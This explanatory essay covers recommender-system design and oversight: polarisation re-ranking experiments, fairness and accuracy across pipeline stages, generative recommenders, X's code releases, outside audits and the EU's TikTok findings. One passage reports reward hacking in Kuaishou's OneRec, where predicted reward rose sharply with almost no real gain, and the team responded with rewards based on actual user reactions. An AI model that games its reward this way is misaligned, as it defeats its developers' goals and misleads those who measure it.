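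The increase on X is especially puzzling because the hostility experiment seems to have reduced time there. The 2024 version of that paper reported no significant change in time spent or in the rates of likes and reposts. But ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which both cover the published version, report that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged slightly more often per post they saw. The hostility experiment re-ranked feeds for a week and the challenge did so for months, so people in the challenge may have had time to adjust. The two also used different rankers, which could explain the difference instead.

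People in the challenge also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Most of this difference came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. The team suggests that news about the other side may be depressing even when it reduces hostility, and says it had no real chance to test the rankers on users and improve them first. The ranker that also moved toxic posts down had no significant effect on experience, so reduced hostility and worse experiences don't have to go together.

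Both groups of researchers defend the size of their effects by comparing them with the long rise in American polarisation. The challenge's change of 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of that rise, and Piccardi and colleagues equate theirs to about three years. These comparisons make small numbers easier to picture, but they don't mean that another year of re-ranking would undo several more years. The challenge's effect after months of treatment was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The two figures also measure different things, since part of the challenge's 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own party, while Piccardi and colleagues' 2.11 includes only greater warmth towards the other party.

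Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker. The ranker would cover phones, less polarised users would share less polarising material, and creators would have a reason to write more constructively. The researchers note that one-off treatments, such as a conversation with an opponent, have larger effects, averaging 5.4 degrees. They add that these effects fade, while a platform can keep using a ranker indefinitely. The point about phones is persuasive because the extension missed most of what people saw. Creators' behaviour is harder to predict because they would also learn to write whatever the classifier rewards.

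### What the labels measure

The challenge team dropped its classifier for "nuance" after discovering that it mainly responded to comment length. A platform that had used it would have encouraged long comments, and researchers who found an effect would have attributed it to nuance. The team also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation because they flagged too much constructive material.

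A language model's accuracy depends on what it is labelling. In the YouTube study, the model's ratings of videos' politics correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings. It was much less reliable at identifying conspiratorial or extreme videos, where it found 88 per cent of those that human judges put in that category, but 38 per cent of the videos it flagged did not belong there. The two people who first labelled the videos also often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so some of the model's apparent errors reflect a vague category. Creators still lose viewers when the model wrongly flags their videos.

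Piccardi and colleagues report that their classifier matched human labels of hostile political posts about as well as trained people matched one another. A classifier can agree well with people on average and still be politically biased. If it rated angry posts by Republicans as more hostile than similar posts by Democrats, the re-ranker would suppress Republicans' posts more. The finding that both parties' feelings changed by similar amounts doesn't rule this out, because it concerns readers rather than the people whose posts were moved down.

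### Who picks the value

In an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, about 2,000 people used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, according to Northwestern University (2026). The third feed limited the influence of politically extreme users instead of judging posts. It reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

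William Brady, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* that the team wasn't making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself" and only wanted users' voices to count more evenly. This differs from labelling posts for hostility, but someone still has to decide who counts as extreme and judge that those people have too much influence.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or government could use their method to force values on people. Letting users set the weights is the obvious protection, but it works poorly for goals that mainly benefit others. For example, everyone benefits from a less polarised country, but only the people who install the feed have to accept a slightly less enjoyable one. Members of the challenge team are now building open-source tools so that Bluesky users can choose feeds like the ones the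 team tested. Users who choose such a feed will have consented to its values, but people who most dislike the other party may be the least likely to choose it.

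## How the stages limit one another, and what happens when they merge

Most of the re-ranking experiments could only rearrange posts that the platform had already selected. If none of the 30 YouTube videos that Ghasemian and colleagues re-ranked in a session came from a local broadcaster, no prompt could have added one. A platform's own re-ranker has the same limit. If its 500 candidates include only three local-news items, it cannot put five on the page. If a pool holds *m* items of some kind and the page has *k* places, the page can show at most the smaller of *m* and *k*. The Add News ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge avoided this limit only by adding stories from outside the feed.

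Scoring can tighten the limit. Suppose a retrieval team raises the number of local stories in the pool from three to 60, but the scoring model predicts few replies to reports on council budgets and ranks all 60 below 150th. At X, only about the top 150 posts reach the step that spreads out similar ones, so that step would have no local news to promote. Users would see the same feed as before, even though the retrieval team's metric would rise twentyfold.

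Late eligibility rules can also undo a re-ranker's choices. A re-ranker might move posts by five local reporters the user doesn't follow into the feed, only for X's stricter visibility checks on such accounts to remove two of them. A company that wants five local stories on the page therefore has to make sure they get through every stage.

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

In Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, the standard is individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For a yes-or-no decision, the chances of a "yes" for two people, *u* and *v*, must satisfy

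|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

where D(u, v) measures how much they differ in ways that matter for that decision. Dwork and Ilvento proved that two decision rules can each meet this standard and still break it when they compete for one place.

Suppose a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser want the same slot, and the household advertiser wins whenever both bid. Two users are equally qualified for the job, so the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. One of them shops far more, so the household advertiser bids for that user with probability 0.8 and for the other with probability 0.2. Although each advertiser is fair by its own measure, the heavy shopper sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the other user.

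The theorem covers every tie-breaking rule, so changing who wins ties doesn't solve the problem. Dwork and Ilvento instead propose choosing one advertiser for each user, by a lottery with the same odds for everyone, and then applying only that advertiser's rule. With an even lottery, both users see the job advertisement a quarter of the time. The heavy shopper's slot now stays empty 35 per cent of the time instead of 10, so the platform sells less advertising space.

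*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies systems that select a group and then score its members, as a recommender does. Its short counterexample also works with songs. A hundred equally good songs are divided into ten fixed groups of ten, and retrieval picks one group at random, so every song has the same 10 per cent chance of being retrieved. The scoring model then gives a score of 1 to every song in one favoured group and 0 to every song in the others. It treats all the songs within any group alike, yet 90 of the hundred can never get a positive score.

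An auditor who checked the two stages separately would pass both, because songs from different groups never appear in the same pool. Scoring each item independently, as X does, would not help, because each song in this example already has a fixed score.

Good intentions can produce a milder version of this problem. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that puts a mentor on every team with a minority employee and later promotes each team's best performer. Minority employees then compete with stronger colleagues more often than similar employees outside the minority do. A music service could make the same mistake if retrieval always fetched a new artist's song together with a famous song in the same style, and the re-ranker kept only the best song of each style.

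The size of a measured bias also depends on which requests an auditor counts. Suppose two equally good songs each enter 1 per cent of pools, and one always takes the top place when retrieved while the other never does. Their chances of the top place differ by only 0.01 over all requests, but by 1 when the auditor counts only the requests that retrieved each song. Dwork and colleagues consider both measures legitimate for different purposes, but on a large platform, where almost every item is missing from almost every pool, the measure over all requests can make a serious bias look negligible.

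They solve this by publishing a policy that describes which scoring functions later teams may use, then designing the selection step to be fair with all of them. Similar items must have similar chances of being selected and of facing each kind of competition. Later teams can change the scoring within the policy without rebuilding the first stage.

These proofs show what can go wrong, not how often it does, and they assume that someone can measure how similar two people or items are. Dwork and Ilvento also warn that parts that look unfair can combine into a fair system. For example, the separate retrieval thresholds that Wang and Joachims proposed for new and established artists may look unfair, but they can correct for unequal errors in the model.

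### Accurate parts and a poor whole

Accuracy has a similar problem. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, divided a recommender's shortfall, or regret, into two parts:

regret = (best item overall − best item in the pool) + (best item in the pool − item shown)

Each term is the reward from showing that item, such as a click or viewing time. A perfect scoring model reduces the last bracket to zero but cannot affect the first.

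They then showed that retrieval can fail because of the examples it is trained on. In their smallest case, one candidate source always returns item A, and another, a linear model that uses only two features of each item, must choose between B and C.

| Item | Features | True average reward | Prediction after training on all items | Prediction after training on B and C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
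| A | (0, −1) | 0.25 | −0.375 | Not needed |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

A and C have opposite values of the same feature, so a model trained on all three items compromises between them and underestimates C. It nominates B, so the pool contains A and B, and even a perfect scoring model can earn only 0.5. Choosing one of the three items at random would earn 0.58 on average. More data doesn't help, because the model is too simple to fit all three.

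Training the source only on its own items fixes this case, but Hron and colleagues built a four-item case where that method fails and training on everything works. Their proof assumes linear models with missing features, one nomination per source and one item shown. They ran experiments on synthetic data and Amazon reviews, not on a live platform. In the Amazon experiments, retrieval caused most of the regret when there were few sources, and scoring did when there were many. About a tenth of the items were ideal choices, so ten sources nominating items at random would include at least one ideal item about 65 per cent of the time. A platform therefore has some reason to keep several different sources, even crude ones.

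### How a re-ranking choice moves upstream

The stages also affect each other over time, because the posts people see supply the next training examples for retrieval and scoring. Suppose the re-ranker puts all three local stories from the pool of 500 into a feed of 35, and the user reacts to them as often as to anything else. Local news was 0.6 per cent of the pool, but it makes up 8.6 per cent of this user's new positive examples. A retrieval model that reproduced that share would put 43 local stories in the next pool. With a real model the increase would be smaller, since it also learns from older behaviour and from other users.

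If the user scrolls past all three stories, the scoring model learns to rank local news lower, and the re-ranker must boost it more to show it next time. The celebrity sleep reminders had a similar upstream effect, changing what the platform recommended weeks after the boost ended.

An A/B test can miss much of a new re-ranker's effect on the retrieval model. If only 5 per cent of users get the new re-ranker and everyone shares one retrieval model, 95 per cent of that model's new training examples come from the old feed. The model may not change much until the company launches the re-ranker to everyone.

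Retrieval also learns less from each request than scoring does, because it gets no user feedback on candidates that the scoring model rejects. This can cause attempts to try unfamiliar items to fail. In *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020) studied a method that favours items the model is uncertain about. The method is close to optimal in a one-stage system, but in a two-stage system its total regret (the shortfall from the best possible choices) can keep growing in proportion to the number of requests.

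### Models that generate recommendations directly

Engineers have tried to avoid conflicts between stages by merging them. In *OneRec* (2025), Deng, Wang and colleagues at Kuaishou replaced retrieval and ranking with one generative model. The later *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains the motive: the platform has hundreds of competing goals, and engineers had been adding rules for them at different stages, so fixing one problem often caused another.

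A generative recommender writes out the identity of an item much as a language model writes a sentence. Engineers first give every video a short code, called a semantic ID. OneRec's codes have three parts, from coarse to fine. To make them, the software groups similar videos around central points, then groups what is left after subtracting each video's nearest centre, and repeats the step once more. The model predicts the parts in order:

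P(video | user) = P(c₁ | user) × P(c₂ | user, c₁) × P(c₃ | user, c₁, c₂)

The first part of a video's code might narrow the choice to something like football and the last part to one clip, although nobody assigns these meanings. The software keeps the most probable partial codes at each step, then looks up the videos that match the finished codes.

Engineers first train OneRec to predict what users watched. They then use reinforcement learning, in which OneRec proposes videos, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring videos more likely to be proposed. In a one-week test on Kuaishou's main app, OneRec alone matched the old system on time spent (+0.01 per cent) but reduced likes by 2 per cent and follows by 2.9 per cent. When the reward model also chose among the generated videos, time spent rose by 0.54 per cent and likes by 2.4 per cent.

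That better version still generates up to 512 candidates and then selects among them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that this makes the generative model a retrieval stage again. They also found that reinforcement learning can make it worse at retrieval. On a dataset of office products, this training raised the share of test cases with the correct next item in the top five by 0.7 percentage points, but lowered the share with it in the top 500 from 52.8 to 47.7 per cent. The records show only one next item per user, so the training penalises other plausible items as if they were wrong. Adding a term that preserved the original order of items outside the sampled set reversed most of this decline. Without such a correction, a team could improve the top of the list while narrowing the range of items available to later steps.

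YouTube merged less of its pipeline. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Gemini language model to generate video codes, but only for candidate generation, so YouTube's later stages remain. Compared with the existing retrieval model, PLUM spread 95 per cent of its impressions across 2.6 times as many different long videos and 13 times as many short ones.

Newer systems differ in how much they replace:

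| System | What the new model replaced | What stayed outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex Music's Gryphon-v2 | More than 15 candidate sources, pre-ranking and ranking | Fixed weights for combining scores |
| Netflix's GenPage | The models that arranged the homepage | In the live test, the existing candidate sets |
| TGR | One stage at a time | Safety, duplicate and business-rule filters |

*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.4 per cent more active users. Users received the model's order with no further re-ranking. The study did not measure artist diversity or how concentrated listening became, so its published metrics would not have shown a shift in plays from lesser-known musicians to stars. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reported a 0.24 per cent gain in Netflix's main engagement metric, one of the company's largest gains from an algorithm in recent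 years. *TGR* (2026) makes replacing one stage at a time a design principle, and requires each new model to match the old one's quality, speed and computing budget.

### Where the choices go

Many of the decision points move into the reward. OneRec's reward model produces a "P-Score", a single number trained against records of several actions at once, with a weight *w* on the error for each action. The Kuaishou team presents this as an improvement on hand-tuned weighted sums, which it considers inaccurate and impersonal. But if the weights are fixed and the network fits its data perfectly, the training error is lowest when

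P-Score = Σ wₐpₐ / Σ wₐ

where pₐ is the probability of action *a* for this user and video. This is an ordinary weighted average, and it puts videos in the same order as a weighted sum would. Engineers still decide how much a like counts compared with a long view, but they do so while training the reward model instead of in the final formula.

A narrow reward has visible drawbacks. When the team rewarded only the predicted chance of viewing and generated 32 candidates per request, reinforcement learning raised the gain in watch time over the old system from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent, but the fall in the number of videos viewed also grew, from 4.2 to 9.9 per cent. Netflix assigns a higher reward to a series watched in one night than to ten minutes of a film. The company tunes its rewards to long-term satisfaction, but a viewer who stayed up later than intended might rank the two differently.

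Other choices enter through the training data. OneRec first learns from videos that the old recommender showed, so it inherits that system's omissions. Its later training discards the half of sessions with the shortest viewing. YouTube samples PLUM's training examples according to a handcrafted reward for each click. Netflix adds random titles as negative examples, which disadvantages rarely shown titles because they appear as negatives far more often than as successes. Wang and colleagues defend this as protection against niche titles whose high scores are mostly noise, but it also favours popular titles.

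Even the item codes can affect which videos people see. Google's engineers trained PLUM's codes so that videos people often watch together get similar ones. If the codes reflected only subject matter, a documentary about a conspiracy theory might have a code close to those of conspiracy videos, and a model that had learned to recommend those videos to someone would be more likely to generate the documentary too. If the codes also reflected audiences, the documentary's code might be closer to those of other documentaries. The engineers had a good technical reason to include information about shared audiences, because removing it cut the share of test videos that PLUM found in its top ten from 14.4 to 12.6 per cent.

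Eligibility rules change least when the stages merge. GenPage blocks forbidden options each time the model chooses a row or title, so a drama cannot appear in a comedy row no matter how high it scores.

### Hidden decisions or one explicit reward?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, worries that neural networks are taking over decisions that people could once inspect. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), he says these decisions are moving "out of view or understanding of even the internal engineers". He was discussing an early 2026 release of X's code that left out the weights. X has since published them, but his point about the network applies more strongly to a model that also does the retrieval.

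Kuaishou's engineers argue that one reward is easier to control than scattered rules. Their best example is content farms, accounts that repost and clip other people's videos. OneRec showed more of these videos than the company wanted, so the team multiplied their reward by a factor below one whenever their share passed a set limit. The videos' exposure fell by 9.6 per cent, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. X already multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, so the team goes too far in calling this kind of control unavailable in traditional systems. The advantage of changing the reward is that it affects which videos the model generates, whereas a multiplier in the scoring stage affects only videos already in the pool.

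Including a goal in the reward doesn't guarantee that the model will optimise for it. In one OneRec experiment, a different training method raised the predicted reward by 5.6 per cent but time in the app by only 0.04 per cent. The team blamed slight reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without achieving what the score is meant to measure. In response, the team added rewards based on users' actual reactions, as *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes. At Netflix, GenPage unexpectedly changed the balance between new and established titles, and between films and series. Wang and colleagues suspect that parts inherited from the old system, including the reward, don't yet suit the new model, but they have not established the cause.

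Each side has a point about a different kind of clarity. A single reward makes the company's goal easier to state. Separate stages make it easier to find out why a particular post is missing, since an engineer can check whether it entered the pool, what score it got and which rule removed it. But the results of Dwork, Hron and their colleagues suggest that such checks aren't a reliable way to judge the whole system. With either design, a company that cares about local news has to count the local stories people see.

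X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and relies on a transformer to learn what each user will do, but it still combines the predictions with explicit weights. Unlike a change to X's weights, a new weight in Kuaishou's P-Score would take effect only after engineers had retrained the reward model and then used it to train the generator. Gryphon-v2 also combines its scores with fixed weights, so a company can merge the stages and still keep a readable formula.

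## Examining a deployed system: code, outside tests and legal duties

Suppose a regional newspaper suspects that a platform's feed demotes local news. Its reporters could read whatever code the company has published, count the local stories that real users receive, or persuade a regulator to demand the company's records. They might find a weight or rule in the code that works against local news, but this would show only that someone could have chosen otherwise. A count would show how much local news users receive, whether or not anyone planned it. The reporters would probably need the company's records to show that designers meant to demote local news, or knew they were doing so and carried on.

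| Evidence | Stages it covers | What it can establish about values |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | Every stage with written rules, but not what trained models have learned | Decision points, and occasionally a stated reason |
| Outside tests | All the stages at once | What users see, and sometimes how it affects them |
| Internal documents and experiments | Any stage, if the company kept records | What designers intended and what they knew |

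### Four releases of code

X has published more of its recommender than any other large social network, in four main instalments.

| Release | What it added | What the company withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 31 March 2023 | Code for the stages and for training the models; the weights, in a separate file | Trained models, user data, most code for detecting posts that break the rules |
| X, 20 January 2026 | A new system, with a ranker based on the company's Grok language model | Weights, trained model, training data |
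| X, 15 May 2026 | Software that runs a request from retrieval to ranking; code for advertisements, analysing posts and finding candidates | Weights, live models, training data |
| X, 13 August 2026 | Weights, filters, visibility rules and many settings | Live models, training data, the prompts for Grok-based classifiers, some labelling rules |

Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained why Twitter's 2023 code release was incomplete. Publishing the trained models or their data would have violated users' privacy, and Twitter feared that people would use the code for its safety classifiers to evade them. He considered the missing classifiers a serious omission because, instead of removing borderline posts, platforms increasingly push them down the feed without telling anyone.

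In January 2026 X withheld its weights "for security reasons", as Engadget reported. That explanation is hard to accept now, because Twitter had published the same kind of numbers in 2023 and X did so again less than seven months later. Preventing evasion is a better reason to withhold the Grok prompts, since a spammer who knew the exact wording could give it to a similar model and rewrite a post until it passed. But withholding the prompts also prevents honest authors from reading the definition of a category that Grok has put them in.

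Musk promised in January to republish the code every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next major release took sixteen weeks. He had made a similar promise in 2023. Social Media Today reports that the company never updated that code, though Narayanan noticed one early revision to the file of weights.

In May, X replaced separate scripts for retrieval and ranking with one that runs both, which helps engineers understand how the parts fit together. But the small demonstration model that came with the new script can't show which posts the live model would choose.

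The August release made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot excerpted. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. But they cannot reproduce anyone's feed without X's trained parameters and its users' histories.

### What the critics still lack

Narayanan thinks that to understand a recommender's effects, outsiders need to know how the company has configured it, including its inputs and its definition of engagement. They also need the trained models and an understanding of the feedback loop between users and the algorithm. The August release disclosed much of the configuration but did little to provide the trained models. Understanding the feedback loop requires experiments on people using the platform, which no release of code could replace.

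Thickstun called the 2023 and January 2026 releases "redacted" and said they gave a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use them for auditing or oversight. That was too harsh on the 2023 release, which showed readers the weights and the multipliers for paying subscribers. The criticism applies even less to the August release. Outsiders have since used the code to find the spam exemption for government accounts and the filter on Brazilian candidates, and both discoveries started public arguments about policy. But people wrote those rules, whereas trained networks produce the retrieval results and the predictions behind each score, so Thickstun's criticism still holds for those parts.

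Two other researchers Engadget interviewed also remain unsatisfied. Mohsen Foroughifar, of Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to see the training data because it might be biased. Ruggero Lazzaroni, of the University of Graz, builds simulated social networks to test other ways of ranking. He said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but lacked the model it needed.

Narayanan's account shows that Twitter's 2023 system was already multiplying predicted probabilities by weights, whereas Lazzaroni described it as ranking posts by the number of likes and shares they had received. The shift from public rules to private predictions therefore began before the Grok-based ranker and was smaller than some January commentary suggested.

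Labels in the code can mislead. The 2023 release included labels for whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Gregor Wiedemann's comment for the Leibniz Institute for Media Research cites earlier versions of the code as direct evidence of preferences for Musk's posts and of measurements that favoured Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to compute metrics, and soon deleted them. If so, the labels did not change any post's score. They could still have affected the feed indirectly, because a team that tracks Musk's reach in every A/B test can reject any change that lowers it. Readers couldn't tell from the code how the company used these metrics.

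### A list of one's own labels

Along with the August code, X began testing a tool that shows people the labels on their own accounts and posts. Eligible users can download a file from the "Under the Hood" page in their settings that lists the labels X applied over the past calendar month. Coleman suggested giving the file and the source code to a language model and asking it what was limiting a post's reach.

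The file is better evidence about eligibility rules than the code alone. The code contains a rule for posts labelled as spam, while the file shows a particular author that X has applied the label to them. An author whom the spam classifier flagged by mistake could find out why strangers stopped seeing their posts.

The tool covers little else. An author with no labels may still have few readers because retrieval rarely selects their posts or because the model predicts few replies, and the file would look the same in either case. X also restricted the test to a random group of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted ten or more times in the past month, so newcomers, who suffer most from wrongly applied spam labels, can't use it.

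### Whether the public code is the code that runs

Several Slashdot commenters doubted that X's servers run the published code. One expected the general structure to be genuine, but not the "levers" that staff can adjust on a live system. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a systematic check.

The suspicion often concerns Musk himself. A 2024 analysis by Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of his posts rose by 138 per cent and reposts by 238 per cent, starting around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. Some of the Slashdot readers took this as evidence that engineers had intervened, while others replied that the endorsement was front-page news and would have drawn attention anyway. Public view counts can't settle the matter, and neither can reading the code, because a special rule could exist on the servers and be missing from the public copy.

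Outsiders could still catch some discrepancies between the published code and the live system. In the August code, X keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation. If test accounts regularly received two posts from the same conversation in one batch, the live system would have to differ from the published one, at least for those accounts. Finding no repeated conversations in a thousand feeds would be weaker evidence that the two match, because many other systems could produce the same result.

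Even if X is honest, readers can't be sure that its public code matches the running system, because the company can turn features on and off by remote settings, and some settings differ between experimental groups. To check this properly, someone with access to the servers would have to compare the running software, its settings and its trained models with the public copy. An EU regulator can demand that kind of access, but it would have to repeat the comparison after each significant change.

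### Test accounts, donated feeds and switched feeds

Outside testers can work without code. They observe what the system delivers, and they differ mainly in whose feed they observe.

Automated test accounts, often called sock puppets, give researchers the most control. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), by Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues, describes 323 experiments with such accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each account first watched videos aligned with one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts viewed about 394,000 videos between 30 April and 11 November 2024.

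Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8 per cent more recommendations that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more recommendations from the opposing party than the Republican accounts did. These differences appeared in all three states and remained after the researchers controlled for likes, views, shares, comments and follower numbers, so the popularity of the videos does not fully explain them. Most of the differences came from videos attacking the other party.

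This is good evidence of a skew in what the accounts received, but much weaker evidence that anyone at TikTok intended it. The model might have learned from real users that people who watch Democratic videos also stop to watch Republican ones, perhaps to argue. A script programmed to watch certain videos also isn't much like a person, who gets bored, follows friends and returns in different moods.

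In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Karan Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) studied records that 347 TikTok users had requested from the company and donated. They classed a video as personalised if it resembled ones the user had already engaged with, for example by sharing a creator or hashtag, and compared the results with those from bots and randomly shuffled histories. They estimated that TikTok drew on users' known interests for a third to a half of the first thousand videos it showed them.

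The remaining videos could have been popular clips, deliberate attempts to learn a new user's tastes, or good matches that the classification missed. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to know what else was available, but a donated history lists only what the user saw. People who request and donate their data may also use the app differently from people who don't.

In the third kind of test, researchers assign real users to different feeds. X lets people choose between For You and the chronological Following feed, so researchers can run such an experiment without the company's help. Germain Gauthier and colleagues paid about 5,000 American users in 2023 to keep to one feed or the other for seven weeks, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026.

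Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement and moved some political opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The experiment found no significant effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect on opinions.

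Gauthier and colleagues offer a good explanation for the asymmetry. People on the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists it had shown them, and kept following them after leaving that feed. A chronological feed is therefore a poor neutral baseline for anyone who has already used the algorithmic one, because the recommender has influenced whose posts it contains.

Random assignment of users makes this the strongest of the three designs for showing that a feed changes people. But such evidence is slow to arrive, and X had replaced the system the participants used by the time the article appeared.

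### Why the tests rarely identify a stage

An item reaches the screen only if it survives every stage, so its overall chance is a product:

P(shown) = P(eligible) × P(retrieved, if eligible) × P(kept by ranking, if retrieved)

Outsiders can normally observe what share of eligible posts reaches a feed, but not the separate effects of retrieval and ranking (here, scoring and re-ranking together). Suppose test accounts receive 2 per cent of one party's eligible posts and 1 per cent of the other's. Retrieval might have selected 20 per cent of the first party's posts and 10 per cent of the second's, with ranking keeping a tenth of each. Or retrieval might have selected 20 per cent of both, with ranking keeping 10 per cent of the first party's and 5 per cent of the second's. Test accounts would receive the same shares in both cases. To remove the difference, engineers would need to look at the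 training of the retrieval model in the first case and the predictions or weights used in ranking in the second.

The switching experiment is an extreme case of this problem. The For You feed differs from the Following feed in its sources, scoring and re-ranking, so the experiment changed all three at once.

Epstein and colleagues came closer to isolating a stage in their study of values on X, because they compared only posts from accounts that each user followed. Retrieval is less able to favour some of these posts over others, so most of the difference probably comes from ranking. The separation isn't perfect, because limits on the age and number of posts also affect which ones get through. The comparison also leaves out posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which retrieval influences most.

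Researchers could measure each factor in the product separately if they had a sample of candidate pools and their scores. Platforms already compute these pools and scores for every request, but outsiders have to ask for them. In Europe, whether they get access depends partly on the law.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These articles matter most for recommenders:

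| Article | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | Explain the main parameters of the recommender, the reasons for their relative importance and any options users have to change them |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks every year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
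| 37 | Very large platforms | Pay for an independent audit every year |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Very large platforms | Give regulators data and explanations, and give approved researchers data |

Article 27 covers decision points only in outline. A platform must name the most significant criteria in its terms and conditions and give the reasons for their relative importance, but it does not have to publish numbers. In the earlier example with X's formula, raising the reply weight from 8 to 9 put a stranger's argument above a friend's photograph. The description "We consider likely replies, and they count for more than likes" would be accurate both before and after that change.

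Articles 34 and 35 are more ambitious because they concern effects. The systemic risks they cover include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's well-being. Article 34 requires platforms to consider the design of their recommender systems, and Article 35 lists changing those systems as a possible remedy. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the arrangement as relying on "self-incrimination", since a company has to explain why its own product is dangerous before the European Commission decides whether it has done enough. An assessor inside the company can examine any stage of the system, which no outsider can do, but also has an incentive to look where problems are unlikely.

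Article 37 audits are the check on that temptation. Auditors may ask for internal documents and test the systems, so they could in principle compare a company's account of its ranking with the software it runs. But the company chooses and pays the auditors, and they judge whether it met its legal duties. A company could pass by assessing a risk carefully and responding reasonably, even if its feed still favoured material many people would prefer not to see.

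Article 38 lets users opt out of personalised ranking without requiring anyone to explain that ranking. A chronological feed or a list of the most popular posts in a country could serve as the alternative. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to find on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from reverting to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal. The switching experiment on X suggests that such an option may protect people better if they choose it from the start than if they choose it after years of following recommended accounts.

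Article 40 could help most in telling the effects of each stage apart. Regulators can require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request non-public data to study systemic risks. The Commission's detailed rules list A/B test results and data on content recommendations as examples. Researchers who obtained candidate pools could find out whether local news is lost at retrieval or at scoring. They might also learn from A/B test results what the company knew when it chose between two rankings.

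### Three sets of findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. Preliminary findings are formal accusations, which the company can answer before any decision. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue.

The first set, on 6 February, concerned addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission said TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely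 meritless", according to Gizmodo's *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*.

The second set, on 24 July, concerned minors' accounts, including an eligibility rule for recommendations. TikTok keeps videos by users under 16 out of the For You feed, but 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts can have theirs recommended to any user, according to a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026)). The Commission considers that minors' accounts fall short of the Act's safety standards. This is the easiest of the three disputes to locate in the software because the rule depends on an age threshold, which someone set at 16 and could have set at 18.

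The third set, on 6 November, challenged the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the resulting streams "rabbit holes". It accuses TikTok of failing to assess them properly, as Article 34 requires, and to reduce them effectively, as Article 35 requires.

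Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. Removing individual videos would not remedy the alleged harm, because it comes from repetition. The officials obtained internal documents and data, and psychologists, psychiatrists and other specialists helped them examine roughly 20,000 videos. One official said the team "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

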